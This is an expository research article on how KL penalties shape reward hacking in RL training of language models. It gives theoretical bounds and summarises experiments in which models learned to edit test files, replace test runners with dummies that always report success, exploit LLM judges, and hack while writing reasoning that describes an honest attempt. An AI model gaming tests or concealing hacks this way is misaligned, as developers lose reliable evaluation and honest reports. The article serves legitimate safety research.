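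Suppose the reference solves a coding problem 1% of the time and, once in a million attempts, produces a hack that passes the tests without solving the problem. Both earn a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.05. The best policy solves the problem almost every time and uses the hack only 0.01% of the time, because the reference produces correct solutions 10,000 times as often as the hack. The hack would have to earn 0.46 more reward to become as common as a correct solution. But if the reference can't solve the problem at all, the best policy uses the hack 99.8% of the time, even with a reward of 1.

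Hard problems should therefore produce more hacking than easy ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute replication of an Anthropic experiment, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that hacking became more consistent when they moved to harder programming problems. They kept problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time.

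### When the reward is too small

A bound in the opposite direction comes from Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*. They consider rewards between 0 and R_max that are positive only on a set of outputs with reference probability ε. The best policy π* then satisfies

TV(π*, π_ref) ≤ (exp(R_max/β) − 1) · ε.

Since no reward is negative, Z is at least 1, so no output outside the set becomes more likely. An output inside the set becomes at most exp(R_max/β) times as likely. The total increase in probability, which equals the total variation, is therefore at most (exp(R_max/β) − 1) times the set's original probability.

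For β = 0.05 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.04% when the largest reward is 0.3 and 2.2% when it is 0.5. Both are almost exact. At the threshold of 0.69, the bound is about twice the true value, and at 1.0 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

Zeng and colleagues see the bound as a problem because they want models to learn long chains of reasoning that rarely succeed at first, and a strong penalty keeps such a model near its reference. When the rare output is a threat, the same bound is a safety guarantee, but only if the reward is zero almost everywhere. A learned reward model gives every response some score, so unless ordinary responses all score about the same, the set of rewarded outputs is the whole output space and the bound is useless.

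With the small values of β common in reasoning training, the KL penalty for making correct answers likely almost never exceeds the reward. For that to happen at β = 0.001 and a reward of 1, the correct answers would need a total probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁴ under the reference policy. When such training fails to find rare solutions, the cause must be the search for them, since the optimal policy would make them likely.

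### Heavy-tailed rewards

A reward with no upper limit can outweigh any KL cost if extreme rewards are not too rare. Kwa and colleagues make this precise by calling a reward *heavy-tailed* if ε(t), the probability that the reference policy earns more than t, shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Then ln(1/ε(t)) becomes negligible compared with t, so for every β, a high enough t exceeds β · ln(1/ε(t)).

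Their theorem states that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy has an expected reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Give all rewards above t a total probability of c/t, and leave the proportions within and outside that group unchanged. Each of these outputs earns more than t, so together they add about (c/t) · t = c to the expected reward, or more. The KL divergence is at most about

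(c/t) · ln(1/ε(t)),

which goes to zero as t grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

The table uses c = 10. The reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability t⁻³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the other. The expected gain is about 10 or more in every row.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, tail t⁻³ (nats) | KL, tail e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
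| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference in all but one of 100,000 responses. Raising the probability slightly more, to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t, makes the expected reward grow without limit as t grows, while the KL still goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues then split the reward into the true value of an output and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can get unlimited reward from the error with almost no KL. They prove in a second theorem that the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only a little when the KL is small, so the true value stays about where it was under the reference. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once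 it becomes a target.

With light tails, each additional unit of reward requires more KL than the last. If the reward follows a normal distribution under the reference, raising its average by k standard deviations takes k²/2 nats, so ten standard deviations take 50 nats. An exponential tail is the borderline case. In the table's last column, each additional unit of reward takes about one more nat, so a penalty keeps the policy near the reference if β is above 1 and does not restrain it if β is below 1.

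A further theorem shows that optimizing a flawed reward can still improve what the developer wants. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The tails must be lighter than exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once β is small.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. They also show that it is not enough to assume only that the error averages zero at every true value. Suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large true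 value. Selecting for higher and higher rewards brings the average true value back to zero.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. The penalised objective has no maximum in this case, and other policies can also score arbitrarily high, including some with a high KL and perhaps a high true value. Kwa and colleagues expect the bad outcome to be more likely when developers hold the KL at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, making the policy's few exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary responses does.

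A bounded reward rules out the limit in the theorem. A test that gives a reward of 0 or 1 is already bounded, and clipping bounds a learned reward. But clipping can do harm when large values are real. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Capping the ratio π/π_ref also works, because its guarantee covers heavy-tailed rewards.

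### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They could not observe the error in the reward directly, so they looked at the distribution of the total reward. If the total reward is light-tailed, the error very probably is too.

They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could belong to a heavy tail. The adversarial string they built by direct search had too low a score, and was far too improbable, to produce the effect.

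This is fair evidence about ordinary text, but the theorem is about extremes. A sample of 16,000 texts seldom contains anything rarer than one in 16,000 (9.7 nats), whereas the policies in the table exploit outputs with reference probabilities of 10⁻⁶ or less, and in most rows far less. The search went further but covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A language model with a limited response length has finitely many outputs, so its reward is technically bounded. A heavy-tailed curve can therefore only be an approximation, and the practical question is whether it fits over a wide enough range.

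Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the true quality of the outputs, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. They expect heavy tails to matter more for rewards tied to real-world outcomes, such as financial returns.

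### Why training may miss the optimum

The best policy under a KL penalty depends on every output the reference could produce, but training learns only from the outputs it samples, so a reward that no sample has received cannot directly influence the update. An output with probability ε appears about once in 1/ε samples. A run with a million responses therefore has a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million output and a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion output.

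Training would be slow even with exact gradients. Suppose the policy's only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A. Without a penalty, gradient ascent raises this parameter at the rate p(1−p) · Δ, which is tiny while p is tiny. Starting from p = ε, reaching 50% takes a time of roughly 1/(εΔ). Reducing ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² roughly doubles the KL cost but makes the training time about a million times as long.

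Adding the penalty replaces Δ in this rate with Δ minus β times the shift in log-odds so far. The shift starts at zero, so the penalty barely slows the first steps and takes effect only later. At the start of training, a rare output stays unlikely because it is seldom sampled.

The sampling argument also limits heavy-tailed rewards in practice. To learn the policy in the last row of the heavy-tail table, a model would normally have to sample an output with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If it did, a reward of a million would stand out in any log of the highest scores. A model that could work out the reward function and plan for it would not need to sample such an output first.

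When no response in a sampled group succeeds, methods like GRPO get no signal from the reward. Only the KL term is left in the update, and Zeng and colleagues note that it pulls the policy back towards the reference. A lone success, however, gets a large weight, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. One success among n responses gets a weight of √(n−1), or 3.9 for a group of 16, whereas each success gets a weight of 1 if half the group succeeds. A rare hack is therefore reinforced unusually strongly when it does appear.

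In several experiments, training runs with nearly the same optimum produced different results. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with ratios Δ/β of 200, 2,000 and 5,000. Even the lowest ratio multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, at the optimum, so the optimal policy would answer nearly every question correctly in all three cases. But accuracy leveled off sooner at the higher ratios, while at the lowest ratio it rose slowly and ended lower. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares periodically replacing the reference policy with lowering β on a schedule that gives the same optimum in each round. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than replacing the reference.

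The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a toy model that chooses each token based only on the previous one. For all eight starting models, KL-penalised training with a strong reward made nearly all outputs valid but almost eliminated their variety. Other policies that the toy model could represent were much closer to the optimum.

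### How a rare behaviour can rise first

The sampling argument assumes that ε stays fixed until the output appears. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one output changes the probability of others. Learning to skip a failing test could make the model more likely to try editing the test file later, even if it never did so before. Training can then reach a rare output through steps that are each only moderately rare under the current policy.

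Li and colleagues measured this effect in a setting small enough that they could compute every probability. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64.

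Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. The best policy under any KL penalty would keep that share. Training without a penalty lowered it to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16%, with large differences between runs, and at three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. With sampled GRPO, it rose by 66 points.

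The shared parameters explain the pattern. Training on each problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on the other problems, and training on each problem that rejects it lowers that probability. When each problem got its own copy of the network, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same error. The experiment shows the mechanism but not how strong it would be in a language model, because the model tested is tiny and these wrong answers were not rare.

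A larger experiment fits the same account. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles and a test file they could edit. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 85% of sampled responses, and in 96% when it always chose the most likely token.

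If the fine-tuned model cheated once in 10,000 responses, raising that rate to 85% takes at least 7.4 nats, compared with 3.5 if it cheated once in a hundred. Surprisingly, honest solutions earned the same reward. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same training produced a model that solved about 78% of the puzzles, and cheating stayed near zero. A policy that only reweighted the reference by reward would have kept cheating rare on any puzzle that the model solved far more often than it cheated. Li and colleagues suggest that training amplified this hack because editing the test file works on every puzzle, just as the wrong answer was accepted on all 64 multiplication problems. They have not tested this explanation on language models.

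The examples also influenced which hack emerged. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overrode the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without such examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after the contaminated fine-tuning, so a small initial probability of cheating does not guarantee that training will amplify it.

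Golechha and colleagues instead raised ε by training models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three hacks. Without hints in the prompt, the original models never used these hacks and the retrained ones very rarely did. After reinforcement learning with β = 0, both Olmo models hacked reliably in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to. Even for Olmo, the researchers had to use larger groups of samples and a looser clip to encourage exploration.

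Models can also learn to hack without planted knowledge. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with no KL penalty and no documents about hacks, changing the mix of tasks as the models mastered some of them. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But Kimi never found the available hack in one group of tasks, and on new tasks the models often tried one exploit and stopped. GPT-OSS-120b learned to hack here but not in the experiment with synthetic documents, although neither run had a penalty, so the tasks and the exploration mattered more than the KL cost.

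### Experiments that vary the penalty

Golechha and colleagues also trained four models with prompts that described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. They tried β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and values up to 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. Models learned to hack with most of these values, and they learned faster when β was low.

The threshold formula makes this unsurprising. Their algorithm divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the reward for passing is at least about 2 higher than the reward for failing. Under an exact penalty with β = 0.02, that gap would make a hack common even if its reference probability were only 10⁻⁴³. With β = 0.1, the reference probability would have to be above about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a hack that the prompt describes is surely more likely than that. These figures are rough because the gap changes during training and common implementations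 of the penalty do not follow its exact gradient.

Unexpectedly, Olmo models with the KL penalty (β = 0.02) more often hacked after writing reasoning that described an honest attempt, while those without it (β = 0) more often mentioned the hack. This comparison rests on a few runs, but it suggests that a penalty can make a hack harder to notice without making it rare.

Results with learned judges are similar. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B that scores answers without reasoning first. The researchers tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used a stronger model to assess the results. The policies exploited the judge to a similar degree at every value.

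A strong enough KL penalty restrains the policy, but it also limits improvement. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising β kept a small Pythia model closer to its reference but reduced exploration. A method that instead suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak in true quality, at a moderate KL.

In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3 in the case where each problem had its own wrong answer. The share of accepted answers that were wrong then stayed at its original level, as the formula for the best policy predicts. Without the penalty, training had reduced that share by 10 percentage points, so the penalty preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.
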